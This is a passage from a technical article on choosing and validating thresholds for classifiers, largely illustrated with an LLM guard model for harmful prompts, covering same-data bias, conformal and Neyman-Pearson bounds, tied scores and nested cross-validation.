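*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports a larger overshoot. Its researchers chose thresholds that refused at most 10% of the benign training prompts, but those thresholds refused 14.0% of the held-out benign prompts. They attribute the difference to the small number of benign prompts. An overshoot of four percentage points would be quite ordinary for a threshold chosen on about 60 benign prompts.

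### A few dozen positive cases

The number of items in the rarer class explains much of why the measured effect varies between studies. In simulations by Leeflang and colleagues, the shape of the score distributions made little difference to the effect once the sample size was fixed.

In *CARE-X*, Ranjit, Porya and colleagues (2026) tested an AI model of the same name, which reads chest X-rays, on 1,047 images from a cardiac intensive care unit in India. The data had very few positives. For each finding, they chose the threshold that best balanced recall against false positives on those same images. When they checked four of the thresholds with three-fold cross-validation, no rate changed by more than 0.038, and they concluded that reusing the images had "negligible practical impact".

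The samples are small enough to convert the recalls back into X-rays:

| Finding | X-rays with the finding | Caught, same data | Caught, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) | 27 | 24 | 23 |
| Mediastinal shift (displaced organs in the chest) | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Fracture | 37 | 23 | 23 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 54 | 45 | 45 |

The largest difference, 0.038, comes from a single X-ray. The other differences in recall, 0.002 and 0.003, are due to rounding. This is mildly reassuring about the four thresholds, but it is weak evidence of the size of the bias. Judging by the PHQ-9 results, recall measured on 27 to 54 positives might be overstated by 2 to 5 percentage points, which is about one X-ray per finding and four or five in total. Ranjit and colleagues found a difference of only one X-ray, but with numbers this small, the gap between one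 and four or five could be chance.

They left out a fifth finding, misplaced tubes and lines, because its 38 positives were too few for stable thresholds, although three of the four findings they kept had even fewer.

A very small test set also makes it hard to separate luck from real improvement. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections whose F1 rose from 0.77 to 0.92 when its developers varied the threshold on a 50-item benchmark. Much of that gain may be real, because the default threshold was a poor fit for the detector, but measuring how much would require separate data. The developers warn that tuning on the final test set gives overly optimistic results.

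### More sensitive choices

The effect also depends on the rule used to choose the threshold. Choosing it to cap false positives left recall unbiased in the monitor benchmark, while choosing it to maximise the Youden index inflated recall in the depression studies.

In the intrusion-detection audit by Moon and colleagues, the rise from 2 to 464 false positives occurred under a third rule, which sets the threshold at the highest benign score. They drew 100 random subsamples of the validation data at each reduced size, but used only one trained model and one computer's records. They present the result as an illustration, and it should not be used to estimate the usual effect.

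Moon and colleagues also measured a stronger form of selection, choosing among checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained 40 models in each of four configurations and compared seven checkpoints from each model. Picking the checkpoint with the best test result, rather than the last one, raised the average of a precision score that runs from 0 to 1 by between 0.16 and 0.33.

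To check whether some earlier checkpoint was better for every model, they chose each model's checkpoint using the test results of the other 39. The average score was then within 0.04 of the last checkpoint's, so most of the gain came from fitting each model's choice to its own test results. The order of the detectors stayed the same. Across a wider set of 30 configurations, the median gain was only 0.032.

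Seven options produced a larger effect here than dozens of thresholds did elsewhere. Neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same items, so their results rise and fall together, whereas a different checkpoint can rearrange all the scores. Attacks were also extremely rare, with 46 targets among 357,173 scored items in one set of labels for one of the two test machines.

In other researchers' released code, the audit found that four of nine intrusion detectors used test labels to choose a checkpoint, a model or a threshold. The paper on one of them, MAGIC, describes setting the threshold by the false positive rate on benign data, but its released code picks the threshold that reaches a target recall on the test set.

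### Flat and two-peaked curves

The bias also depends on how flat the curve of the combined score is near the best threshold, because when several thresholds are almost equally good, chance determines which one is chosen. Even among PHQ-9 samples of 1,000 people, only 33% gave the population's best cut-off of 8, although 79% gave 7, 8 or 9. The Youden index was still only 1.2 points too high on average.

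The separate error rates varied much more, mostly because the cut-offs differed. Across all sample sizes, when the chosen cut-off was 5 or lower, the reported FPR was 16 to 17 points above the population's FPR at a cut-off of 8. When the chosen cut-off was 11 or higher, the reported FPR was 9 to 11 points below it. A developer with a flat curve could therefore report an accurate combined score and still ship a threshold that produces far more false positives than one chosen on another sample would.

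The choice is even less stable when the curve has two separate peaks. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tests a system in which a small model checks factual claims and sends those below a confidence threshold to a large language model. The researchers chose that threshold 1,000 times on different parts of a set of 495 claims. They got 0.80 in 669 cases and the highest available setting in 253. The small model sends 17.2% of claims to the large model at 0.80 and 64.8% at the highest setting.

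The best same-data score was 75.8, and 95% of the cross-validated scores lay between 72.1 and 75.8, so reusing the data raised the score by a few points at most. But the large model would have to check almost four times as many claims at one peak as at the other. The chosen thresholds passed an average of 29.9% of claims on to the large model, but this average falls between the two peaks and doesn't represent the rate at either.

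## A finished classifier: correcting the same-data figure or setting data aside

The developer's classifier is frozen, so only the threshold remains to be chosen. The developer can choose it on all 2,000 benign prompts and correct the printed FPR with a formula, or hold some prompts back and measure the FPR on those. When the threshold is set by a cap on false positives, the formula gives the more accurate figure. Holding prompts back is worthwhile mainly when the developer has used the prompts to choose more than the threshold, or has used a rule that has no formula. A developer who has promised users that the FPR will stay below 1% needs a stricter threshold.

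### Keeping every prompt and correcting the figure

The true FPR of a threshold set at the 21st highest of 2,000 benign scores follows a Beta(21, 1,980) distribution. The developer can therefore report "expected FPR 1.05%, 95% range 0.65% to 1.54%" instead of "FPR 1.0%". If the cap allows m flags among n benign prompts, the distribution is Beta(m+1, n−m). In Excel, BETA.INV(0.975, 21, 1980) returns the upper end of the range in this example.

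The usual error bar, two standard errors either side of 1.0%, would run from 0.56% to 1.44%, which is a little too low at both ends. The miss rate of 20% needs no correction, and its ordinary standard error of 2.3 percentage points still applies.

Anyone who knows the cap and the number of benign prompts can repeat this calculation without seeing any scores. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calls the distribution universal for this reason, and uses it to work out how many calibration items an application needs. A cap of 1% needs more than the 1,000 items that *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests are enough for most purposes. With 1,000 benign prompts, the true FPR has a standard deviation of 0.33 percentage points, a third of the rate, whereas at a target of 10%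 it would be 0.95 points, about a tenth of the rate.

### Dividing the prompts once

Suppose the developer instead sets the threshold at the 11th highest score among 1,000 of the benign prompts, then counts how many of the other 1,000 are flagged. All 300 harmful prompts can stay in the test set, because a threshold set to cap false positives depends only on benign prompts.

| | All 2,000 choose | 1,000 choose, 1,000 test |
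|---|---|---|
| Printed FPR | 1.05%, from the formula | Share of test prompts flagged |
| Typical error of the printed FPR | 0.23 points | 0.33 points |
| Expected true FPR | 1.05% | 1.10% |
| Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1.5% | 3% | 12% |

When all the prompts are used to choose the threshold, the printed figure is wrong only because the threshold landed somewhat high or low. A test set of 1,000 prompts instead introduces chance error in counting false positives, with a standard error of √(0.011 × 0.989/1,000), or 0.33 points. Splitting the data removes a bias of 0.05 points, but the correction formula does too. Even a developer who ignores the formula and prints 1.0% has an average squared error about half that of the split. The split also produces a worse threshold, whose true FPR varies more from one dataset to the next.

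Testing on half the data doubles the variance, so as a rough rule, splitting the data gives a smaller typical error only when the bias from reuse is larger than the standard error on the full data. Here the bias is 0.05 points and the standard error is about 0.23. If the developer had maximised the Youden index instead, the bias in recall would probably be about one point, against a standard error of 2.3, and reuse would still give a slightly smaller typical error. In the audit of intrusion detectors, however, choosing among saved copies of a model raised a precision score by between 0.16 and 0.33, which is more than any plausible standard error.

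*Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis* (Cilluffo, Fasola and colleagues, 2019) used simulations to compare reusing all the data with splitting it, for medical tests whose cut-off maximizes the Youden index. In one setting, each study had 50 people, about 20 of them healthy. When the same data was used to choose the cut-off and estimate the FPR, the estimate averaged 12.6%, while the true rate was 18.4%. When half the data was used to choose the cut-off and the other half to test it, the estimate averaged 20.3%, which matched the true rate for cut-offs chosen that way. But the split estimates had a standard deviation of 17.5 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for reuse, and the true FPR was about two points higher because each cut-off was chosen using only 25 people.

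Cilluffo and colleagues recommend separate test data, and bias matters as well as typical error. Someone comparing twenty published guard models has good reason to prefer noisy but unbiased figures, because averaging reduces chance error but not bias.

A test set also works with any selection rule. There is no simple formula for the optimism of a threshold chosen for the best F1 or picked by looking at a chart, but the developer can still count errors on prompts that played no part in the choice. The same test set accounts for everything else the developer decided using the calibration half. Suppose the developer tried four wordings of the classifier's instructions and kept the one with the best recall at the cap. That choice makes recall on the same prompts too high, and the formula for the threshold doesn't correct for it, but recall on a fresh test set is still unbiased.

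A random split does little to check the formula's assumptions. If no scores tie, the number of test prompts that score above the threshold depends only on the random division, so it averages 11 per 1,000 whether the prompts are independent or come from twenty templates with a hundred variations each. With templates, variations of the same prompt land in both halves, so the test half looks reassuring even though prompts from a new template might behave quite differently. To test for this, the developer has to keep all the prompts from each template in the same half.

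The number of flags in the test half also varies widely. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* gives the exact distribution for a finite batch of new items. With 1,000 calibration prompts and 1,000 test prompts, the count lies between 3 and 21 about 96% of the time. So a test FPR of 0.3% or 2.1% would not, on its own, show that anything had gone wrong.

A developer who has already split the data can recover most of the lost precision by combining the information from both parts. If x of the 1,000 test prompts are flagged, the best estimate of the true FPR is (11 + x)/2,001, with a typical error of again about 0.23 points. With x = 10, the estimate is 1.05%, the same as the corrected figure for the whole dataset. However, this estimate relies on the formula, so it loses part of the benefit of splitting the data.

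### Choosing again on all the prompts

A threshold chosen on all of the data is better on average than one chosen on half of it, because it uses twice as many benign prompts. But if only the half-data threshold was tested, its test figure is a surprisingly poor estimate of the final threshold's error rate.

When all 2,000 scores are ranked together, the number of flags in the test half depends only on how the random split divided the top-ranked prompts. The split has no effect on the final threshold, which is the 21st highest score overall. If no scores tie, the test FPR is therefore statistically independent of the shipped threshold's true FPR, so it can't show whether that threshold came out high or low. As an estimate of the shipped threshold's FPR, it has a typical error of 0.52 points, more than twice that of the corrected figure.

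So a developer who caps the FPR and plans to use all the prompts in the end should skip the split and report 1.05% with its range. A developer who wants a tested figure should ship the threshold that was tested. That independence does not hold for other selection rules, where a test on half the data still gives a fair idea of how well the rule works. Even then, the developer should report that the tested and shipped thresholds are different.

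### A threshold that keeps the cap

Correcting the reported figure doesn't make the cap hold. The developer's true FPR still exceeds 1% in 56% of repetitions. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, found the same problem using 1,000 simulated datasets and a cap of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds chosen by the usual rule kept the true rate under the cap, and five-fold cross-validation did no better. With a frozen classifier, cross-validation can hardly help, because the average FPR of five equal folds at a given threshold is the FPR of all the data.

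Their remedy allows fewer flags. They call it an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces scores. The user sets a cap, here 1%, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, here 5%. The algorithm finds the lowest threshold that satisfies both.

The developer can repeat the calculation that gave the 56%, using fewer flags. The number of the 2,000 prompts in the highest-scoring 1% of all benign items has a binomial distribution. The chance of 12 or fewer is 3.8%, and the chance of 13 or fewer is 6.5%. The developer may therefore flag at most 12 benign prompts instead of 20, which puts the threshold at the 13th highest score. The same-data FPR is then 0.6%, and the expected true FPR is 13/2,001, or 0.65%.

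The same argument gives a minimum amount of data. The highest threshold this method can choose is the highest benign score, which flags none of the n prompts. That threshold breaks a 1% cap only if all n prompts fall outside the top 1% of benign scores. The chance of this is 0.99^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. For a 0.1% cap the minimum is 2,995, so a developer with 2,000 benign prompts cannot give such a guarantee by this method. By the same calculation, a developer who wants to miss at most 5% of harmful prompts, with 95% confidence, needs at least 59 harmful prompts.

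*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this idea to the older tolerance limits of the statistician Samuel Wilks, which bound the share of a population lying beyond an observed value. The guarantee requires very little of the classifier. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that it holds for any amount of training data, although the training data affect how many items of the other class the classifier gets wrong. The original algorithm uses half of the benign data for training and the other half to set the threshold. If the classifier is frozen, all 2,000 prompts can be used to set the threshold.

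Tong and colleagues give as their main limitation that the items in each class must be independent draws from the same source. Prompts written from templates violate that condition here, as they do for the corrected figure.

A developer who does not want to move the threshold can use the same calculation to report an upper limit on the true FPR at the existing one. With the threshold at the 21st highest score, the true FPR is at most 1.45% with 95% confidence. Keeping the threshold and reporting this limit is often the better choice, because a 1% cap is usually a judgement about how many interruptions users will tolerate, and few products would suffer much at 1.2%. If the cap is in a contract or a published commitment, the stricter threshold makes more sense.

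### The cost in missed harm

A stricter threshold misses more harmful prompts, and how many more depends on the classifier. For a rough estimate, we can assume that benign and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that recall is 80% at a true FPR of 1%. The last column of the table gives recall at the stricter threshold's expected FPR.

| Benign prompts | Flags under the plain 1% cap | Flags allowed with 95% confidence | Expected true FPR of the stricter threshold | Recall |
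|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2 | 0 | 0.33% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 0.50% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 12 | 0.65% | 75% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 176 | 0.88% | 79% |

With 2,000 benign prompts, the guarantee lowers recall by about five points, so the classifier misses 14 more of the 300 harmful prompts. Splitting the data and requiring 95% confidence on the calibration half lowers recall by eight points. With 20,000 benign prompts, the guarantee lowers recall by about one point. Benign prompts are much easier to collect than harmful ones, so collecting more of them is usually a better way to get the guarantee than accepting more missed attacks.

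Lowering the FPR can reduce recall far more when a classifier's two groups of scores overlap. In *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024) compared cut-offs for a COVID-19 antibody test on 445 negative and 245 positive blood samples. One cut-off had an FPR of 2.2% and a recall of 63%, and another had an FPR of 0.7% and a recall of 27%. That means the second cut-off produced seven fewer false positives but missed nearly 90 more positive samples.

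### Bounds that hold for many thresholds at once

The umbrella algorithm requires the developer to commit to one rule in advance. A developer who prefers to compare the results for many thresholds, including their recall, before picking one needs FPR bounds that hold for all the thresholds at once.

The best-known bound of this kind is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the measured FPR can be from the true FPR at all thresholds at once. For n benign prompts and 95% confidence, the two differ by at most √(ln 40/(2n)). With n = 2,000 this is 3.0 percentage points, so a measured 1% would be compatible with a true 4%. If the developer only needs to limit how far the true FPR exceeds the measured one, the margin is 2.7 points. Even a threshold that flagged none of the 2,000 prompts therefore couldn't be certified as having a true FPR of 1% or less. Certifying any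 threshold at that level would take at least about 15,000 benign prompts.

The inequality is so weak here because it uses the same allowance for every threshold, and that allowance must be large enough for thresholds that flag half of all benign prompts, where chance error is five times as large as at 1%. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves a local version whose allowance depends on the part of the curve. For thresholds with a true FPR of up to 2%, the developer's allowance is about 0.7 percentage points, which is much smaller but still too much to add to a 1% cap.

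A better approach is to test the candidate thresholds one by one. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) start with the hypothesis that a candidate's error rate is above the cap. They then calculate a p-value for that candidate, which here is the chance of seeing so few flags if the true FPR were exactly 1%. A threshold passes if its p-value is small enough, and the method keeps the chance of passing even one bad threshold below a chosen level such as 5%.

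The two main ways to do this are the Bonferroni correction and fixed-sequence testing. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the candidates. With 100 thresholds, each needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, which allows at most 6 flagged benign prompts. Fixed-sequence testing starts at the highest threshold and moves down, testing each one at the full 5% and stopping at the first failure. It needs no correction for the number of candidates, provided the developer fixed the order before looking at the data. Every threshold that flags at most 12 benign prompts would pass, the same limit as with the umbrella algorithm.

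That agreement holds because the FPR can only rise as the threshold falls. The lowest threshold that passes is the only one that could plausibly be too low, so in effect there is just one test to get right. Learn then Test also lets the developer safely use any threshold that passed and choose among them by any criterion, even one measured on the same data, "without concern about double-dipping". The guarantee covers only the capped rate, so if the developer picks the threshold with the best measured recall, that recall is still optimistic.

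The method also handles error measures that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, such as the timing score in the benchmark of misuse monitors. It can also cap two rates together by using the larger of their p-values. Suppose the developer wants an FPR of at most 1% and an FNR of at most 30%, and a threshold chosen in advance flags 12 benign prompts and misses 75 harmful ones. The p-values are 3.8% and 3.2%, so the threshold passes. The order of testing needs more thought when two rates are capped, because the highest threshold misses nearly every harmful prompt and a test that began there would fail at once.

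Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a two-rate version on images, with 1,000 random splits and an allowed failure rate of 10%. It exceeded the caps in 10% of the splits, so the guarantee held and the method was no stricter than it needed to be. They also tested uniform bounds of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz type and describe the practical performance of these bounds as "quite poor".

The Bonferroni version is easier to explain to an outsider, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) shows its drawback in practice. The task was to decide when to accept an image classifier's answer and when to abstain, with an error rate of at most 5% among the accepted answers. Gogulapati compared 315 rules, which combined five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each score and three sizes of calibration set. Gogulapati set all the candidate thresholds on separate data before using any calibration labels, then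 calculated an upper bound on each rule's error rate at a confidence level strict enough for all 315 bounds to hold together with 95% probability.

With 1,000 calibration images, the best-performing rule for one of the scores accepted 846 and made 15 errors on them, or 1.8%. The upper bound on its error rate was 4.0%, but would have been about 2.7% if it had been the only rule tested. Its error rate on 10,000 test images was 2.05%, well below the 5% target, so a less cautious procedure could have accepted more images. With only 250 calibration images, two of the five scores had no threshold that could be certified at 5%. Gogulapati notes that a smaller family of rules might have done better. The study used one dataset and trained one network once, so it illustrates these effects but doesn't show how large they are in general.

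The table applies these methods to the developer's 1% cap, with the same bell curves as before for the recall.

| Method, at 95% confidence | Flags allowed among 2,000 benign prompts | Approximate recall |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella algorithm, or fixed-sequence testing | 12 | 75% |
| Bonferroni correction for 100 thresholds | 6 | 68% |
| Bonferroni correction for 315 rules | 5 | 66% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality | No threshold qualifies | – |

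For a single classifier with a cap on false positives, there is no reason to use the methods in the lower rows. The Bonferroni correction is worth using when the developer is comparing several classifiers or scores and has no natural order in which to test them.

### Tied scores

Everything so far assumes that no two benign prompts have the same score near the threshold. Many guard models break that assumption, especially language models that write out reasoning before giving a verdict.

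Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, examined a guard of this type that screens text and images. Its scores are almost always extreme by the time it gives its verdict, with 99.8% at zero or one. At an FPR of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na compares it with his own guard, which reads a probability from a single pass through the model. That guard's scores are spread over the whole range, which leaves room to move the threshold.

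Suppose, for example, that 60 of the developer's 2,000 benign prompts and 240 of the 300 harmful ones all score exactly 1. A threshold just below 1 flags all of these prompts, giving an FPR of 3% and a recall of 80%. A threshold of 1 flags nothing. Under a 1% cap on the FPR, the developer has to use the higher threshold, and recall falls to zero.

The developer could break the ties at random by adding a tiny random number to each score. Flagging a third of the block would give an FPR of 1% and a recall of about 27%. This restores the formulas exactly, but two identical requests could get different treatment, which is hard to justify to a user. A better first step is to check whether the ties are real. A probability that a program stores as 1.0 may come from log-odds (the z that the classifier computes before converting it to a probability) of 12 for one prompt and 20 for another, and a threshold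 on the log-odds can separate them. If the log-odds are also equal, the developer needs a different score to separate the prompts.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that tied scores can only lower the true FPR. With ties, 1.05% is therefore an upper bound on the expected FPR for a threshold at the 21st highest score. The upper end of the range, 1.54%, remains valid, but the lower end, 0.65%, does not. The umbrella algorithm's guarantee likewise still holds as an upper bound. With heavy ties, the corrected figure may be far above the real rate, and this is one of the cases where a separate test set gives a much more useful number.

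### Very low caps

Some developers want caps well below 1%, like the 0.1% Anthropic used for its jailbreak classifiers. With 2,000 benign prompts, a 0.1% cap allows two flags, and the threshold depends on the three highest scores. The 95% range for the true FPR is about 0.03% to 0.36%.

Extreme-value methods use more of the data. They fit a curve to the upper tail of the benign scores and read the threshold off the curve. Pugh and colleagues take the highest 5% or 10% of scores and assume that the amounts by which they exceed the start of the tail follow an exponential distribution. If the tail starts at u and the average excess is e, the threshold is

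u + e × ln(share of scores in the tail / target FPR)

If the developer's top 5% of benign scores, 100 in all, start at 2.0 on the log-odds scale and exceed 2.0 by 0.5 on average, the threshold for a target of 0.1% is 2.0 + 0.5 × ln(50), or about 3.96. The threshold now depends on 100 scores instead of three.

Pugh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated datasets for each of two antibody tests, with a target FPR of 0.5%. For the first test, with 200 negative samples, the ordinary cut-off was too low by 0.37 units on average, and the one from the top 10% by only 0.02. The typical error fell from 0.80 to 0.65. For the second test, whose highest negative scores were more thinly spread, the typical error fell from 5.28 to 4.28, but the average cut-off was further below the right value than with the ordinary method. With 50 negative samples, the gains were small, and in one case the ordinary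 method did better. On average, every method they tried set the cut-off too low, which produces more false positives than the target. For a target of 5%, they recommend the ordinary method.

These methods come without a guarantee, because nobody can check the shape of a tail where there are no data. An exponential tail makes sense for a classifier's log-odds but not for its probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. If a guard's scores pile up at one value, there is no tail to fit. Benign traffic may also contain a small group of alarming-looking requests, from security researchers for instance, that score far above everything else. A smooth curve fitted to the top 5% of scores could miss that group entirely.

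If more benign prompts are available, collecting them is safer. With 20,000 prompts, a 0.1% cap allows 20 flags, or 12 if the developer wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below the cap. These limits are the same as for 2,000 prompts and a 1% cap.

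## Cross-validation when training choices and the threshold share the data

So far the developer's classifier has been frozen, and the developer has used the 2,300 prompts only to choose a threshold and estimate two error rates. Many developers have no other labelled data and must also train the classifier on those prompts, which can make the error rates far more misleading. If a language model turns each prompt into 4,096 numbers, a linear classifier on those numbers has more weights than there are prompts, so it can almost always separate the 300 harmful prompts from the 2,000 benign ones perfectly, even if the labels were random. Its error rates on its own training prompts would then be zero, whatever its true rates.

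Cross-validation avoids this by scoring every prompt with a classifier that did not train on it. People use it both to choose a model and to assess one. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone was the first to clearly separate those uses. Problems arise when people use a single run for both.

### From plain to nested cross-validation

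The simplest version works when the developer has fixed the training settings and the threshold in advance:

```
divide the prompts at random into 5 folds
for each fold:
    train the classifier on the other 4 folds
    count its errors on this fold at the fixed threshold
report: total errors / total prompts (benign and harmful separately)
ship:   the classifier trained on all 5 folds, at the fixed threshold
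```

Each of the five classifiers trains on 1,600 benign and 240 harmful prompts, while the shipped classifier trains on all 2,300. More training data usually helps, so the reported error rates tend to be slightly too high. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues point out in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) that this overestimate shrinks as the number of folds grows.

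If the data also determine the threshold, the developer has to choose it again in every round, without looking at the test fold:

```
define FIT(prompts):
    set aside a random quarter of the prompts for calibration
    train the classifier on the rest
    choose the threshold on the calibration quarter
    return the classifier and its threshold

for each of the 5 folds:
    run FIT on the other 4 folds
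    count the errors of the result on this fold
report: total errors / total prompts
ship:   the result of FIT on all the prompts
```

The calibration quarter matters because a classifier gives lower scores to benign prompts it trained on than to new ones, so a threshold set on training scores would be too low and flag too many new benign prompts. But the calibration quarter holds only 400 benign prompts in each round, so a 1% cap allows four flags and the expected true FPR is 5/401, or 1.25%, which is above the cap.

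Often the developer also wants to compare training settings, random seeds or kinds of classifier. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, state the principle that applies here: every step of building the classifier, including tuning, has to be repeated inside each loop. This gives full nested cross-validation:

```
define CHOOSE(folds):
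    for each candidate (settings and seed):
        for each of these folds:
            train the candidate on the others and score this one
        choose the candidate's threshold on the resulting scores
        record its FNR at that threshold
    keep the candidate with the lowest FNR, and its threshold
    train that candidate on all of these folds
    return the classifier and its threshold

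for each of the 5 outer folds:
    run CHOOSE on the other 4 folds
    count the errors of the result on this outer fold
report: total errors / total prompts
ship:   the result of CHOOSE on all 5 folds
```

The outer loop is still plain cross-validation. Tsamardinos and colleagues also describe tuning as part of the training method, and the outer loop as a test of that larger method. The FNRs recorded inside CHOOSE are optimistic, but CHOOSE uses them only to pick a winner, and they are not reported.

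Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computing time. With K outer folds and C candidates, Tsamardinos and colleagues count K²C + K + 1 trainings, which is 256 for five folds and ten candidates and 2,506 for five folds and a hundred candidates. That is practical for a linear classifier that trains in seconds, but seldom for a fine-tuned language model.

Seeds are hard to choose this way. A seed fixes the random starting point of training, and one that works well on four folds may not work well on five, because the data have changed. To benefit from a lucky seed, a developer can train one copy per seed, pick the best on a validation set and ship that copy without retraining it. This whole procedure can still be run inside an outer cross-validation loop.

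### What the outer figure describes

Nested cross-validation produces five classifiers, each with its own threshold, but the developer ships the classifier and threshold from one more run on all the data. Tsamardinos and colleagues say that students often ask which of the fold models to use, and that none of them should be used.

The outer figure therefore estimates the procedure's error rate, meaning the average the developer would get by running CHOOSE on many datasets about four fifths the size of this one. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* makes the same distinction for gene-based tests, noting that once all the data have been used to build one specific model, no independent data remain to measure that model's error. *Estimating misclassification error* goes further and warns against using cross-validation to estimate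 the fixed error of one trained classifier.

For most developers, the procedure's average is still useful because it is the best available prediction of the error rates of a classifier built that way. They might write, "Our procedure gives an average FPR of 1.2% and FNR of 21% in five-fold nested cross-validation, and we shipped the classifier it produced from the full data." A developer who has to state a particular classifier's rates, for a contract or a regulator, needs to test it on prompts that were not used for training, training choices or setting the threshold, without retraining it afterwards.

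The estimate is also slightly biased. Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on simulated data with no signal, where every classifier has a true error of 50%, and the average estimate was 54.2%. They attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't be the full explanation, because a smaller training set cannot push the true error above 50% when there is nothing to learn. A more likely cause is that they left out one sample at a time from two classes of 20, so the held-out sample's class had 19 training samples against the other's 20, which made the classifier favor the wrong class. Folds that keep the same mix of harmful and benign prompts largely avoid this problem.

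### Pooling the scores and choosing afterwards

A popular shortcut falls between plain and nested cross-validation. The developer runs plain cross-validation, pools the 2,300 out-of-fold scores, and uses them both to choose a threshold and to calculate the error rates.

Out-of-fold scoring removes the bias from training, since no classifier scored its own training prompts. The bias from choosing the threshold remains, though the term "out-of-fold" can hide it. As with the frozen classifier, the reported FPR just repeats the 1% cap, and the best F1 or Youden index is too high on average.

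For a single threshold and a few thousand prompts, this leftover bias is usually small, and it is different from the error of testing on training data. Mixing the scores of different classifiers can do more harm.

Each fold's classifier has its own weights w and constant b. Two classifiers can rank every prompt in the same order even though one scores every prompt half a unit higher. They would work equally well if each had its own threshold, but a shared threshold gives them different error rates. Suppose that benign and harmful scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that each classifier, with its own threshold, would have a recall of 80% at an FPR of 1%. The table shows the results when the five folds' scores are shifted by the amounts on the left and the developer sets one threshold for a pooled FPR of 1%.

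| Shift of the fold's scores | FPR at the shared threshold | Recall at the shared threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 2.5% | 89% |
| +0.25 | 1.3% | 83% |
| 0 | 0.7% | 76% |
| −0.25 | 0.3% | 68% |
| −0.50 | 0.2% | 58% |
| All folds pooled | 1.0% | 75% |

Pooled recall is 75%, five points lower than any of the classifiers would achieve with its own threshold. Mixed scales can therefore make a classifier look worse, and may hide the optimism from choosing the threshold. The FPR is a greater concern because the shipped classifier is a sixth one with its own shift, and its FPR at the pooled threshold could plausibly be 0.2% or 2.5%.

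Tsamardinos and colleagues similarly warn about any performance measure that compares scores across folds. The remedy is to reuse the rule for choosing the threshold in each fold, rather than the threshold itself. If each round applies "the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of calibration prompts" to its own classifier, a shift in the scores moves the threshold by the same amount, and the classifier still flags the same prompts.

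CHOOSE has a milder version of the problem, since it sets the threshold on scores from several inner classifiers and then applies it to a retrained one. But the outer fold tests the retrained classifier at that threshold, so the reported rates reflect any mismatch. If the outer FPR is far from the cap, a developer can switch to a calibration slice and skip the retraining.

### Picking the best of many candidates

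Chance can affect the choice among separately trained candidates much more than the choice among neighbouring thresholds. Suppose several candidates all have a true FNR of 10%. On 300 harmful prompts, each measured FNR has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/300), or 1.7 percentage points. The lowest measured FNR is then lowest only by chance, and a developer who reports it will usually understate the true rate.

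If the errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the luckiest candidate falls, on average, 0.56 standard errors below the mean when there are two candidates, 1.54 when there are ten, 2.51 when there are a hundred and 3.24 when there are a thousand. Multiplying these figures by the standard error of 1.7 points gives the optimism.

| Equally good candidates | Average lowest FNR, independent errors | Optimism, independent errors | Optimism, correlation of 0.75 |
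|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 7.3% | 2.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 5.7% | 4.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4% | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |

(The bell curve slightly overstates the larger figures, because a count of misses has a shorter tail on the low side.)

The last column is more realistic because candidates tested on the same 300 prompts tend to miss the same difficult ones, so part of the chance error is common to all of them. That shared part doesn't affect which candidate scores best. If the correlation between candidates is ρ, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance differs between them, and the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

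By comparison, the developer's capped FPR was 0.05 points too low. Capping the FPR also no longer protects the FNR if the developer trains ten candidates, caps each one's FPR at 1% and keeps the one with the fewest misses. Nested cross-validation restores that protection because it measures the chosen candidate's FNR on harmful prompts that were not used to choose it.

Varma and Simon use the same reasoning to show that some optimism is nearly certain. If each of k independent error estimates is equally likely to be above or below the true error rate, the lowest estimate is below it with probability 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 99.9% for ten candidates.

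Their experiment shows how much cross-validation can underestimate a tuned classifier's error when there is little data. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 samples, each sample consisting of 6,000 random numbers unrelated to its class. For each dataset they tuned a classifier by choosing the settings with the lowest cross-validated error, then measured its true error on 20,000 new samples. That lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for a method called shrunken centroids, which has one setting, and 41.7% for a support vector machine with two settings. The true error was 50% for both. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the estimate was over 20 percentage points too low.

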